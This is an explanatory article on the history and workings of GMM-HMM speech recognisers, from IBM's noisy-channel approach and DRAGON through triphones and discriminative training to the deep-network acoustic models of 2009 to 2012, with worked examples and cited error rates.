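# GMM-HMM speech recognition and its replacement by deep neural networks

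## How did speech recognition become a problem in statistics?

Automatic speech recognition is the conversion of speech into text by computer. From the 1980s to about 2012, the leading recognisers used two statistical models. The hidden Markov model (HMM), a chain of unobserved states, each with its own probabilities of emitting different sounds, modelled the timing of speech. The Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, scored how well a short slice of sound fitted a given state. Between 2009 and 2012, groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM replaced the Gaussian mixtures with deep neural networks, layered networks of simple units that learn from examples. Error rates fell, on some tasks by a third.

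Speech recognition is hard because no two utterances of a word are alike. Accents differ, people run their words together, and the equipment adds variation. A handbook chapter, *Speech Recognition* (2013), lists microphone distance, the telephone line and background noise among the causes, and reports that the gap between machines and human listeners is widest in noisy or echoing rooms.

Researchers score a recogniser by its word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "list the ships in the gulf" and the recogniser prints "list ships in the golf", it has deleted one word and substituted another, so the WER is 2/6, or 33%. Early reports often give the percentage of words recognised correctly instead. That figure ignores inserted words, so it can make a system look better than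 its WER would.

### The most probable sentence

A statistical recogniser looks for the word sequence W that is most probable given the sound A. Nobody can estimate that probability by counting, since almost every recording is new. Bayes' rule turns the problem round: P(W|A) equals P(A|W)P(W)/P(A), and because P(A) is the same for every candidate sentence, the search can ignore it. What remains is

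Ŵ = arg max P(A|W) P(W)

where Ŵ is the recogniser's answer. The first factor, the acoustic model, gives the probability of the sound if the speaker said those words. The second, the language model, gives the probability of the words before anyone has heard a sound. "Ships in the gulf" and "ships in the golf" sound nearly the same, so the acoustic model can barely separate them, but the language model can.

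This formulation came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. Frederick Jelinek, who took over IBM's speech group in 1972, and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written their doctoral theses in that field. Jelinek explained in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, his acceptance speech for a 2009 award, that they treated the speaker's sentence as the input to a noisy channel and the sound as its garbled output. IBM coined the terms "acoustic model" and "language model". Separating the two models also let a laboratory estimate the acoustic model from transcribed recordings and the language model from text alone, which is far cheaper to collect.

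### ARPA's project, DRAGON and Harpy

Most of the field was then taking a different approach. In 1971 the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) began a five-year programme in "speech understanding". Raj Reddy, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the programme's targets in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, written about 1977: connected speech from many speakers, a 1,000-word vocabulary, a narrow task, and errors of meaning in fewer than 10% of cases. His group's first system, Hearsay-I, had separate modules for sound, syntax and meaning. Each module proposed words and the others rated them. When the task was chess, the meaning module used the board position to rule out readings that made no sense.

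Other groups wrote down their knowledge of speech in even more specific ways. At the Stanford Research Institute, each word in the vocabulary had its own set of Fortran subroutines that searched the signal for that word. Engineers elsewhere stored recorded examples of words or sounds, called templates, and changed their timing to match each new recording.

James Baker, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, wanted a single model for all of speech recognition. He had worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses from 1963 to 1972, according to a biography by the Saras Institute. Leonard Baum and his colleagues there published the mathematics of HMMs in the late 1960s. *The Hidden Markov Model*, a memoir by Rabiner, who later helped popularise the method, traces Baker's idea to his reading of those papers.

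Baker (1975), in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, described the resulting system, DRAGON. It began with a network of all the sentences the task's grammar allowed. It replaced each word with a smaller network of the word's pronunciations, and each sound in a pronunciation with states that it could match against the signal. Each path through the finished network therefore represented one sentence, pronounced in a particular way and at a particular pace. For every hundredth of a second and every state, DRAGON recorded the score of the best path ending there and that path's previous state. At the end of the utterance, it traced the best path backwards. It never discarded a hypothesis on early evidence, so a poor match on the first word could not permanently commit the search to the wrong path.

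DRAGON was slow. By Baker's formula, each second of speech took 20.9 seconds to recognize, plus 0.067 seconds for each state in the network, or about three minutes in total for his largest network, which had 2,356 states. On 102 test utterances from five tasks, with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words, DRAGON got 49% of the utterances entirely right and 83% of the 578 words. According to Reddy, DRAGON got 51% of sentences wrong and Hearsay-I 69%, but DRAGON ran at a fifth to a tenth of Hearsay-I's speed.

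Harpy was the system that met ARPA's targets. Another Carnegie Mellon student, Bruce Lowerre, first demonstrated it in September 1976. On a document-retrieval task with 1,011 words, Harpy had a word error rate of 3%, misunderstood 5% of sentences, and ran about ten times faster than the targets required. Jelinek later called DRAGON "clearly the best" recogniser of the ARPA years, but the measured results do not support him. Reddy named Harpy and Hearsay-II, the successor to Hearsay-I, as the best performers at the end of the programme. DRAGON, Harpy and both Hearsays all came from Reddy's laboratory, so he had little reason to underrate any of them.

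Jelinek's argument is stronger on design. Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), presents Harpy as the result of systematically comparing Hearsay-I with DRAGON. Harpy kept DRAGON's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving from state to state, and it followed only a few of the best paths at a time, a shortcut now known as beam search. The winner of the ARPA programme was therefore only partly statistical, and the part it left out later came to dominate the field. Reddy noted in passing that the systems after DRAGON "do not use the Markov Model".

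### IBM: from nonsense sentences to office letters

IBM entered the field for commercial reasons. According to Jelinek, managers worried that computers would soon be fast enough for every existing purpose, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would need a lot of computing power.

How much Baker influenced IBM's work is hard to determine. Rabiner writes that HMMs reached IBM when Baker and his wife Janet, also a speech researcher, joined its staff. He dates the move to the late 1970s, but according to the Saras biography, James Baker was at IBM from 1974, and Baker says in his thesis that he finished editing it there. Baker also describes IBM's recogniser as already seeking the most probable word sequence, though it compared words with an error-prone string of phonetic symbols rather than with the sound itself. IBM probably arrived at the probabilistic goal independently, and the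 Bakers brought a more thorough way of pursuing it.

The group first worked with an artificial language called the New Raleigh grammar, a network that chose words at random to form sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." The probabilities of these sentences were known exactly, so the researchers could work on the acoustic model without estimating P(W). Speakers read the sentences aloud in a soundproof room, and the system reduced each hundredth of a second of sound to one of 200 symbols.

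Around 1978 the group moved to real English, using sentences from IBM's internal correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. To make the task easier, it required speakers to pause between words and to train the system on their own voices. Jelinek's team had promised management that the recogniser would run in essentially real time by 1984, and it did. The system was called Tangora, after Albert Tangora, a typist who kept up 147 words a minute for an hour in 1923. Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues (1987), in *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer*, reported a 20,000-word version that ran on a personal computer fitted with IBM signal processors. According to IBM, as reported in the trade journal Tech Monitor, 20,000 words covered 97% of those a speaker was likely to use in business. New users had to supply about 20 minutes of speech, according to Bahl, Brown and colleagues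 (1988), in *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition*.

To recognize real letters, IBM had to estimate how probable an English sentence is, a problem it had avoided by using the artificial grammar. Stan Petrick, one of three linguists on loan to the group, said he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did. The computer designer John Cocke suggested trigrams, and the group settled for them. A trigram model assumes that the probability of a word depends only on the two words before it, and estimates that probability by counting. If "ships in" occurs 50 times in a body of text and "port" follows it 10 times, the estimated probability of "port" after "ships in" is 10/50, or 0.2.

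Counting breaks down on triples that the text happens not to contain. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion triples, so most of them will be missing from any collection of letters. If "ships in Galveston" never occurs, its estimate is zero. The probability of a sentence is a product, so the whole sentence then scores zero, and the recogniser must get it wrong however clearly the speaker says it. IBM's first remedy, a form of what engineers call smoothing, was to mix three estimates:

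P(w₃|w₁,w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃|w₁,w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃|w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Here f is a relative frequency in the text, and the three weights λ add up to one. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that "Galveston" follows "in" once in a thousand times, and that it makes up one word in ten thousand overall. The triple is then given a probability of 0 + 0.0003 + 0.00001, or 0.00031, which is small, but clear evidence from the sound can overcome it.

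Linguists objected that a chain of this kind could not describe a language. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, concede that no natural language fits even a context-free grammar, which is much richer than a Markov chain. They answer that the designer should put into the hidden state whatever part of the past matters for the future, and accept that the model is an approximation and not a claim about language. That is a fair defence of the framework, but it does not show that two words of context are enough. Even Jelinek's own group was "sure" that grammar would do better, and in 1987 it commissioned a large collection of hand-parsed sentences from the University of Lancaster from which to learn a grammar. Adding parts of speech to the model did not help. More elaborate models built on decision trees did, but too little to justify the trouble.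 Better smoothing formulas kept models of this family, called n-grams, in use for decades.

### How the method spread

Lawrence Rabiner writes that HMMs stayed inside Carnegie Mellon and IBM until the end of the 1970s. They then spread through courses and lectures. IBM's researchers taught courses in Italy in 1980, at MIT in 1983 and in Austria in 1986. In 1980 the Institute for Defense Analyses got special permission to invite outsiders to a set of lectures on HMMs. Three people from Bell Labs attended, and two of them, Mohan Sondhi and Steve Levinson, then lectured to their colleagues at Bell Labs and drew Rabiner into the work. Bell Labs published a series of papers over the next few years, including work on Gaussian mixtures, an advance that Jelinek also credits to IBM. Rabiner's tutorial in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in February 1989 presented the whole method in a form that engineers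 could apply directly.

By 1991 HMMs were the predominant method in speech recognition. In *Hidden Markov Models for Speech Recognition*, Juang and Rabiner (1991) attributed this to their precise mathematical framework, ready-made training algorithms, flexibility, ease of implementation and clearly better accuracy. The statistical approach also had critics in neighbouring fields. When Jelinek's group applied the same formula to translation from French, an anonymous conference reviewer wrote in 1988 that "the crude force of computers is not science".

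Common tests made the comparisons possible. After a DARPA meeting in the autumn of 1986, Texas Instruments recorded the Resource Management corpus, a collection of sentences read aloud about naval ships and their locations. (In his speech, Jelinek attributes these sentences to the ARPA project of the 1970s, which had ended a decade earlier.) *Resource Management RM1 2.0*, the catalogue entry by Price, Fisher and colleagues (1993), lists 80 speakers for training systems meant to work with any voice, 12 more who each read 600 sentences for systems tuned to one voice, and material from five DARPA tests between March 1987 and October 1989.

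The first of those tests was modest. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) specified that "Hong-Kong" counted as one word and "Bering Strait" as two, but laboratories could use their own scoring software and did not have to report inserted words. Visitors also read sentences live to the systems at Carnegie Mellon and at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. The systems processed three to five sentences in half an hour.

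Carnegie Mellon's entry, Sphinx, brought the HMM back to Reddy's laboratory. According to Huang, Baker and Reddy, it introduced speaker independence for large vocabularies and continuous speech together. Its designers achieved this mainly by training on more speech from more people. The same article also calls Sphinx the first system to demonstrate speaker-independent recognition, in 1987, which is too broad because Bell Labs had published on speaker-independent recognition of isolated words in 1983. Sphinx-II followed in 1992 and had the highest accuracy in that year's DARPA evaluation, helped by sharing parameters between similar states so that each had enough data.

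Juang and Rabiner reported 96% word accuracy for the best speaker-independent systems on 1,000-word tasks. Harpy had a slightly lower word error rate, 3%, in 1976, but it relied on templates made for each speaker. The newer systems could transcribe a new speaker's words without such templates. Juang and Rabiner said no system could reliably recognise ordinary conversation.

Cambridge University's HTK, a toolkit for building HMMs, spread the method further by giving other laboratories ready-made standard components, so newcomers could start from a working recogniser.

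The Bakers commercialised the method through Dragon Systems, which they founded in 1982. *Large Vocabulary Natural Language Speech Recognition in Software* (Baker and Baker, 1987) described a recogniser that ran almost entirely on an ordinary personal computer, with one simple 8-bit chip to help capture the sound. Like Tangora, it required pauses between words and training for each speaker. The company consistently aimed for the best recognition that would run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. Huang, Baker and Reddy attributed its success to simplified algorithms that gave more accuracy for the money, rather than to lower error rates than its rivals had.

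Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which let people dictate without pausing, followed 15 years later, in 1997. The Saras biography calls it the first general-purpose commercial dictation system, but it is not a fully independent source, since Janet Baker is the contact for the institute's history project. By then vocabulary size hardly mattered to users. They counted every unrecognised word as an error, whether or not it was in the dictionary, so dictation programs had to learn new names and places as people used them.

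## How does a GMM-HMM recogniser turn sound into words?

Recognisers of the 1990s and 2000s shared a basic framework. Gales and Young (2007), in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition*, described it as having barely changed in a decade, although the techniques within it had grown far more elaborate. Signal processing turns the recording into a series of vectors. HMMs and Gaussian mixtures then give the probability of those vectors for any proposed string of words, and a search program combines this with the trigram probabilities to find the most probable sentence.

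### Frames

Every 10 milliseconds, a recogniser describes the signal with a vector of numbers called a frame. It computes each frame from a window of about 25 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames share more than half of their audio.

A Fourier transform first measures the energy at each frequency in the window. The program pools these energies into about 20 bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as the ear does, and takes their logarithms. It then applies a cosine transform, which rewrites the 20 values as a sum of wave shapes, and keeps the weights of the smoothest shapes, called cepstral coefficients. The first coefficient gives the average loudness, and later ones describe increasingly fine detail of the spectrum.

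The cosine transform reduces the correlation between neighbouring bands, which tend to rise and fall together. A Gaussian over 39 correlated numbers needs 39 variances and a covariance for each of the 741 pairs. If the numbers are uncorrelated, the 39 variances are enough. Cepstral coefficients are close enough to uncorrelated that most systems dropped the covariances.

A single frame does not show how the sound is changing. Engineers therefore added each coefficient's rate of change, measured over the surrounding frames, and the rate at which that rate was changing. This expanded the 13 coefficients for each frame to 39 numbers.

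### Chains of states

The acoustic model works with phones, the basic speech sounds, such as the vowel in "table". Gales and Young count about 40 in English, and Jelinek about 50. Each phone has an HMM with three states, which correspond roughly to its beginning, middle and end. At every frame the HMM either stays in its current state or moves to the next, so it can fit both long and short versions of the same vowel.

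A pronunciation dictionary gives each word as a sequence of phones. The recogniser joins the phones' chains of states into words and sentences, much as DRAGON did. "Bat" has three phones with three states each, so its model is a chain of nine states. A laboratory can add a word to the vocabulary by typing in its pronunciation, without recording anyone saying it.

Each state also needs a density b(x), which measures how well a frame x fits it. A single bell curve is a poor choice, because differences of sex and accent produce several separate clusters of values for the same sound. A Gaussian mixture adds several curves together. If each frame were a single number, the density would be

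b(x) = Σ w N(x; μ, σ²)

where N is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the weights w add up to one. Suppose a state has two Gaussians with weights 0.6 and 0.4, means 0 and 3, and a variance of 1, and the frame's value is 1. The height of the first curve at that point is 0.242 and that of the second is 0.054. The density is 0.6 × 0.242 + 0.4 × 0.054, or about 0.167, and the first Gaussian accounts for 87% of it. With 39 numbers per frame, each Gaussian becomes a product of 39 such curves.

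IBM's early recognisers could not use densities of this kind because they reduced each frame to one of 200 symbols. They gave each frame the symbol of the nearest stored template, so a frame halfway between two templates got the same symbol as one that matched a template exactly.

Bell Labs and IBM are both credited with the move to mixtures, but Bell Labs' claim is better documented. Rabiner lists Bell Labs papers from the mid-1980s, including a 1985 paper on recognising isolated digits with mixtures, whereas Jelinek gives no date for IBM's work. Rabiner and Jelinek were each describing their own group, but Gales and Young, who belonged to neither, also credit Bell Labs with introducing HMMs with continuous densities. IBM may still have made the move independently.

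### Adding up the paths

Take a model with two states and a recording of three frames. The model must start in state 1 and end in state 2. From state 1 it stays put with probability a₁₁ = 0.6 and moves on with probability a₁₂ = 0.4. Once in state 2 it remains there, so a₂₂ = 1. Suppose the densities are:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| State 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

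Only two paths are possible, since the model can move to state 2 either at the third frame or at the second. The score of a path is the product of its densities and its transition probabilities:

- States 1, 1, 2: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0144
- States 1, 2, 2: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.036

Either path could have produced the sound, so the model's score for the recording is the sum of the two paths' scores, 0.0504. This is P(A|W) in the formula for the most probable sentence.

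Listing every path soon becomes impractical. Ten phones make a chain of 30 states, and there are about 9 × 10²⁴ ways to spread those over one second of speech. The forward algorithm instead keeps one number per state, the total score of all the paths that end there. After frame 2, the totals are 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06 for state 1 and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 for state 2. At frame 3, the total for state 2 is (0.06 × 0.4 + 0.06 × 1) × 0.6, which is 0.0504 again. For the chains used in speech, the work grows only with the number of states times the number of frames (Paul, 1990, *Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models*).

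Most systems recognised speech with the Viterbi algorithm, as DRAGON had. It keeps only the best path into each state instead of summing all the paths as the forward algorithm does. At frame 3 it keeps the larger of 0.024 and 0.06, so the score is 0.06 × 0.6 = 0.036. Tracing the choices backwards gives states 1, 2, 2. Keeping only the best path can select the wrong word. A rival word with a single possible path scoring 0.04 would beat 0.036, although its total is lower than the first word's 0.0504. Jelinek says that IBM adopted the Viterbi search knowing it was not optimal.

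The language model allows far too many word sequences for a full recogniser to follow them all, so the program drops the low-scoring ones as it searches, much as Harpy did. It also adds the logarithms of probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because the product of thousands of small numbers is too small for a computer to store.

When the words are already known, the same search assigns every frame of the recording to a state, a process called forced alignment. Forced alignment produced the labels used to train the neural networks that later replaced the Gaussian mixtures.

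### Training without labels

If every frame of the training recordings were labelled with its correct state, the Gaussians could be estimated by taking averages, but labelling hundreds of hours of speech this way is impractical. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, called Baum-Welch or forward-backward when applied to HMMs, needs only the recordings and their transcripts. It uses the current model to compute the probability that each frame belongs to each state, recomputes the averages with those probabilities as weights, and repeats.

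In the example, the first path contributes 0.0144 of the total of 0.0504. Frame 2 is in state 1 on that path and in state 2 on the other, so EM counts it as 29% state 1 and 71% state 2. With one Gaussian per state, the new mean for state 1 is a weighted average of frame 1, with weight 1, and frame 2, with weight 0.29. The mean for state 2 uses the remaining 0.71 of frame 2 and all of frame 3. If the states have mixtures, EM also divides each state's share of a frame among its Gaussians, as in the earlier example where the first Gaussian took 87%.

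The transition probabilities change too. The model stays in state 1 for an average of 0.29 extra frames and leaves it exactly once, so the new a₁₁ is 0.29/1.29, or 0.22, and a₁₂ is 0.78. This change alone raises the recording's score from 0.0504 to about 0.080.

Training can begin with every Gaussian set to the average of all the speech. EM never lowers the probability of the training data from one round to the next, but it may settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best possible. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) call the introduction of EM the biggest single advance in the field's history, though they propose replacing the Gaussian mixtures in the model it trained.

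### Triphones and tied states

"Mood" and "cool" have the same vowel in the dictionary, but the consonants on either side make it sound very different. A single model for the phone has to combine these versions. IBM addressed this with the triphone, a phone modelled together with its left and right neighbours. "Table", which IBM wrote as T EI B L, became four triphones, one of them an EI between T and B. The context also has to extend across word boundaries because, in "stop that" for example, the following consonant suppresses the burst of air that normally ends a "p".

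Fifty phones give 50³ = 125,000 triphones, or 375,000 states at three states each. Many of these never occur in the training recordings, and most of the others are rare. Laboratories therefore made similar states share their Gaussians, using a decision tree to choose which states to group.

For the vowel in "town", for example, the training program starts by pooling the middle state from every triphone of that vowel. It then tries a prepared list of questions about the neighbouring phones, such as whether the next one is a nasal like "n", and splits the pool by the question that most improves the fit to the training data. It keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way. The states left together at the end are tied, meaning that they share one set of Gaussians. In Gales and Young's illustration, this vowel has the same middle state after "t" and after "s" if "n" follows. A triphone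 missing from the recordings can be assigned to a group with the same questions, because its neighbours are known. A large system typically ended with between 1,000 and 10,000 tied states.

Microsoft's baseline of 2011 was near the top of that range. According to Seide, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, it had 9,304 tied states with 40 Gaussians each, or 372,160 Gaussians. Each of these has 39 means and 39 variances, which makes 78 numbers, and one mixture weight:

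9,304 × 40 × 78 + 9,304 × 40 ≈ 29.4 million

The training set was 309 hours of Switchboard, a corpus of recorded US telephone conversations. At 100 frames a second, that is 111 million frames, or about 300 for each Gaussian in the tied model. Without tying, 375,000 states with 40 Gaussians each would have had about seven frames per Gaussian. Keeping all the covariances would have given the tied model more than 300 million parameters. Seide and colleagues found that using more than 40 Gaussians per state did not improve the EM-trained system.

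### Training against rivals and adapting to speakers

EM training adjusts the model of the correct transcript to fit the sound, regardless of how well the models of wrong transcripts fit. Suppose the correct word scores 0.050 and a wrong word scores 0.040. A change that raises the correct word to 0.060 and the wrong word to 0.070 counts as an improvement under EM, but the recogniser now chooses the wrong word. This would not matter if the model described speech exactly and the training data were unlimited.

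Discriminative training repairs the fault by changing the goal. One common version maximises the probability of the correct transcript given the sound:

P(A|W) P(W) / Σ P(A|V) P(V)

where W is the correct transcript and the sum runs over every possible transcript V, including W. In the example the change lowers this ratio from 56% to 46% if the two words are equally likely beforehand, so the training would reject it. The drawback is cost, since finding the serious rivals means running the recogniser over the whole training set. The method also tends to overfit. Paul wrote in 1990 that such methods needed much more computation than EM and had not yet brought a general improvement. By 2007 they were becoming standard, and Gales and Young put the typical reduction in errors at around 10%.

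Even a well-trained model describes an average of its training speakers, and a new voice may be far from that average. One remedy is to correct for differences in vocal tract length. A longer tract has lower resonances, so the program stretches or compresses the frequency scale to compensate. Seide and colleagues tried 20 settings for each speaker and kept the one with the highest score.

A more general remedy is to multiply every frame by a matrix and add a constant vector, both chosen to make the speaker's frames fit the existing Gaussians. With 39 numbers per frame, this takes 1,560 parameters per speaker, few enough to estimate from a conversation. Nobody has to transcribe the new speaker's words, because the recogniser produces a first transcript, uses it, errors included, to estimate the matrix and vector, and then recognises the speech again.

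Seide and colleagues added these techniques to their Switchboard system one at a time:

| Technique added | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None (EM training only) | 28.7% |
| Learned projection of the features | 26.5% |
| Discriminative training | 23.6% |
| Vocal-tract correction | 21.5% |
| Matrix for each speaker | 20.4% |

The projection in the second row compresses 52 features to 39, separating the sounds better and removing more of the correlation between the features. Together the four steps cut errors by 29% without changing the basic design. The absolute error rates may be slightly too low, because 36 of the 40 test speakers also appeared in the training data, in other conversations. The researchers found similar behaviour on a second test set with no such overlap.

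### What the model gets wrong

An HMM treats each frame as independent of all the others once the state is known. Real frames are not independent, because they overlap and come from the same voice in the same room. If a speaker's "s" is unusual, every frame of it matches poorly for the same reason, but the model treats each one as separate evidence. The resulting probabilities are far too extreme, and one candidate sentence usually gets almost all the probability. Engineers compensated by multiplying the logarithm of the language model's probability by a factor found by experiment, usually between 8 and 20, instead of the factor of 1 that Bayes' rule gives.

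The HMM also models duration crudely. With a₁₁ = 0.6, the chance that a state lasts one frame is 0.4, two frames 0.24 and three frames 0.144, so the shortest duration is always the most probable. Researchers tried more realistic distributions, but according to Gales and Young, these brought only small gains with small vocabularies and almost none with large ones.

GMM systems lost more accuracy because they made poor use of neighbouring frames. A phone is easier to identify from a tenth of a second of sound than from one frame, but 11 frames of 39 numbers make a vector of 429 heavily correlated values. Diagonal Gaussians fit such data badly, and a full set of variances and covariances would need 92,235 numbers for each Gaussian. GMM systems had to use rates of change instead, or projections that reduced a wide window to a few dozen numbers. When Seide and colleagues gave a network with one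 hidden layer five extra frames on each side, its errors fell by 14%, nearly twice the gain that GMM systems got from neighbouring frames.

Hinton and colleagues attribute the difficulty to geometry. With enough Gaussians, a mixture can match any distribution, but it describes points near a curved surface inefficiently. Their example is a sphere. A centre, a radius and a thickness completely define a thin spherical shell. Covering a shell whose radius is ten times its thickness takes, very roughly, a thousand round Gaussians as wide as the shell is thick. Diagonal Gaussians do little better, because they can flatten only along the axes and the surface faces every direction. Full-covariance Gaussians can tilt to lie along the surface, so a few dozen might be enough, but each needs many more parameters and much more computation.

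Hinton and colleagues argue that speech probably has this kind of structure, since a speaker produces it by moving a small number of articulators, such as the tongue and lips. The several hundred coefficients in a window would then vary in only a few underlying ways, along a curved surface in the space of all the coefficients. Hinton and colleagues believed this but did not measure the surface. If they were right, adding Gaussians would help only as long as there was enough speech to train each one, and Microsoft's system already had only 300 frames per Gaussian.

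## Why did deep networks replace Gaussian mixtures between 2009 and 2012?

The idea of scoring HMM states with a neural network was 20 years old in 2009. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a curve that maps it to between 0 and 1. The last layer has one unit for each possible answer, and its outputs add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The training procedure, called backpropagation, compares these outputs with the correct answer and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, working from the last layer back to the first.

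### The hybrid of 1989

Around 1989 Hervé Bourlard of Philips and Nelson Morgan of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley put such a network inside an HMM recogniser. The two models do not fit together directly. A network estimates P(s|x), the probability of state s given the frame x, but the HMM needs P(x|s), the probability of the frame given the state. Bayes' rule connects them:

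P(x|s) = P(s|x) P(x) / P(s)

P(x) is the same for every state, so dropping it doesn't change the search result. That leaves P(s|x)/P(s), where P(s) is the share of training frames that belong to state s.

Suppose a vowel state accounts for 2% of the training frames and silence for 40%, and the network gives a new frame a probability of 0.30 for the vowel and 0.60 for silence. Dividing each probability by the state's share of the training frames gives the vowel a score of 0.30/0.02 = 15 and silence a score of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. Silence had the higher probability only because it is so common. The rest of the recogniser already allows for how common each sound is, so without the division, these frequencies would be counted twice.

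Bourlard and Morgan's *A Continuous Speech Recognition System Embedding MLP into HMM* tested the method on German sentences with a 918-word vocabulary. For the first speaker, the raw network outputs gave a word recognition rate of 27.3%, and dividing them by P(s) raised it to 49.7%. Widening the input from one frame to nine raised it to 51.9%, still below the 52.6% of a simple HMM without a network. With better frame labels, the network later reached 65.3% and the simple HMM 56.9%, but in a test on three speakers with cruder labels, the network's lead ranged from 0.1 to 5.3 points. The simple HMM was also a weak baseline, since it reduced each frame to one of 132 symbols and had no Gaussian mixtures.

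These networks were tiny. The version with nine frames had 1,188 inputs, 20 hidden units (the units between input and output) and 50 outputs, or about 25,000 weights. It learned from 26,767 frames, or four and a half minutes of speech. The best network in the first round of tests had no hidden units at all.

Hybrids grew during the 1990s but did not displace Gaussian mixtures. Their outputs usually stood for whole phones or phone states regardless of context, so the vowels of "mood" and "cool" shared the same outputs, while GMM systems came to use thousands of tied states. Networks had always learned to separate the right state from the wrong ones, but they lost this advantage when discriminative training gave GMM systems a similar ability. Dong Yu of Microsoft told Chang (2011), in an interview for *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, that this was why commercial recognisers did not use networks.

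Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, add speaker adaptation and training that takes less computation. EM training divides easily among computers because each machine can process its share of the recordings and send back totals. Backpropagation is harder to divide because it usually changes the weights after every small batch of frames, and the next batch needs the new weights. By the 2000s, neural networks in practical speech recognition mainly supplied extra features to Gaussian mixtures.

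### Pretraining and the first results

Researchers had long suspected that networks with many hidden layers would be more powerful, but they were hard to train. The logistic function, the usual activation function, has a slope of at most 0.25, so an error signal passing back through six layers shrinks at least 4,096-fold unless the weights compensate. If the weights are too large, the signal can grow exponentially instead.

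In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton's group at Toronto introduced a way round this called pretraining, which sets the initial weights by modelling the input without any labels. It trains one layer at a time. The program feeds in a window of speech and switches each hidden unit on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights. It then reconstructs the input from the hidden units and computes the hidden units again from the reconstruction. The weight between input v and hidden unit h changes by

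Δw = ε(⟨vh⟩ for the data − ⟨vh⟩ for the reconstruction)

where ⟨vh⟩ is the average product of the two values and ε is a small step size. The changes make the reconstructions more like real speech. The hidden units' values then become the input for training the next layer. Once all the layers are in place, the program adds an output layer and trains the whole network with backpropagation.

Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton presented the first speech results at a workshop in 2009, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*. They used TIMIT, a small corpus of read sentences, and measured the phone error rate, which is the WER with phones in place of words. Their best network had an error rate of 23.0%, against 24.4% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Adding a second hidden layer reduced the error a great deal, but the test results levelled off after the fourth layer.

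A later network with eight layers reached an error rate of 20.7%. It took frequency-band energies as input, without the cosine transform that Gaussian mixtures needed. By then IBM had reduced a GMM system's error rate to 21.7% on the same test by applying refinements from large-vocabulary recognisers, so the network led by only one percentage point. The network was still simpler in design, because it predicted context-independent phone states.

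### How the groups came together

According to Vincent Vanhoucke's slides *Acoustic Modeling and Deep Learning* (2013), Li Deng of Microsoft reviewed the Toronto paper, did not believe it and asked for tables of the network's confusions as proof. Vanhoucke worked at Google, so this is a second-hand account. Deng's own recollection, in Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition and Related Applications*, does not mention disbelief but supports the claim that he was interested in the errors. The network was only slightly better than a model that Deng had built on the dynamics of speech production, but Microsoft found that the two made very different mistakes, which encouraged it to continue. Deng, Yu and Hinton organised the 2009 workshop together.

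Hinton's students then took the method to industry. In the summers of 2010 and 2011, George Dahl interned at Microsoft, Abdel-rahman Mohamed at IBM and Navdeep Jaitly at Google. Jaitly and his co-authors thank Will Neveitt for starting the collaboration with Google.

At Microsoft, Yu proposed having the network predict tied states directly. Most researchers had assumed a network could not handle thousands of outputs. Yu, Dahl, Deng and Alex Acero described the resulting system, which had 761 tied states, in *Context-Dependent Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. The team trained it on 24 hours of Bing voice searches, and it got 30.4% of test sentences wrong, compared with 36.2% for a GMM system with discriminative training. Tied states were clearly better than context-free ones, even when the labels came from the same alignment.

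Yu presented the work to Microsoft's Asian laboratory in October 2010. Frank Seide, a researcher there, joined the project and applied the same method to Switchboard. Training took about 20 days and produced a new version of the network every few hours. Seide told Chang that he tested each version, hoping for a gain of 16 to 20%, and saw the gain exceed 30%. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu reported a WER of 18.5% on a set of test calls from 2003, against 27.4% for the GMM baseline.

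Google and IBM soon had results of their own. Hinton and colleagues collected them in their 2012 review, which Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM wrote jointly:

| Task | Hours of training speech | GMM-HMM error | DNN-HMM error | Relative cut | Baseline adapted to speakers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% | No |
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% | No |
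| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% | No |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% | Yes |
| IBM broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% | Yes |

Google's voice input baseline had much more training data than the network, so 23% probably understates that gain. The two smallest gains are the only two against speaker-adapted baselines. They may also be smaller because IBM had only 50 hours of speech and Google kept most layers of its YouTube network small to save time.

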